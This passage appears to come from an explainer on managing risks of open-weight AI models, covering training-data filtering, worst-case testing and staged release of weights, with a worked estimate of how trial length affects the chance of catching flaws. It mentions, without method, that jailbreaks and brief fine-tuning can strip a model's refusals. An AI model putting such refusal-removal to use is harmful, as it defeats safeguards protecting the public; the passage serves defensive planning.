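Filtering has the best evidence of lasting protection, but its errors are the most expensive to correct. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after months of training must either restart training or release a model trained on material the filter should have removed. Testing the filter on small models first can reduce this risk. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, and recommends combining filtering with other defences.

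Worst-case testing is useful alongside any of the other three measures because it shows whether they worked. It is also the only one of the four that could reveal an ability nobody had thought to filter out or unlearn.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can keep some ability to correct mistakes by delaying the release of the weights. It might first offer the model only through its own service, then give the weights to a few trusted testers, and publish them if nothing serious turns up. During the first stage, the developer can respond to a jailbreak as the provider of a closed model would.

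Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, advocates staged releases. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes release as irreversible and proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each point. The company considers conditions in the world as well as the model itself, since defenders may need time to prepare. It is also researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence, which would make the later stages safer.

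Each stage can reveal different flaws. Users of a hosted service may find jailbreaks, but to discover that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning remove every refusal, outside testers need the weights or permission to fine-tune a hosted copy. Giving them the weights risks a leak, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model, so the developer might keep the weights on its own computers and let the testers work there.

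The stages also have to last long enough for testers to find serious flaws. Suppose testers would take an average of one month to find a serious flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. A two-week trial, the length Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, would have about a 39% chance of catching it, and a three-month trial about a 95% chance. But with a longer trial, the developer loses customers, honest users wait longer, and competitors may publish a similar model first.

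If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the model's refusals before publishing. But if they find that a fine-tuned copy can do something dangerous, better refusals will not help. The developer then has to either keep the weights private or remove the ability in a way that survives fine-tuning, which may mean filtering the training data and retraining the model.
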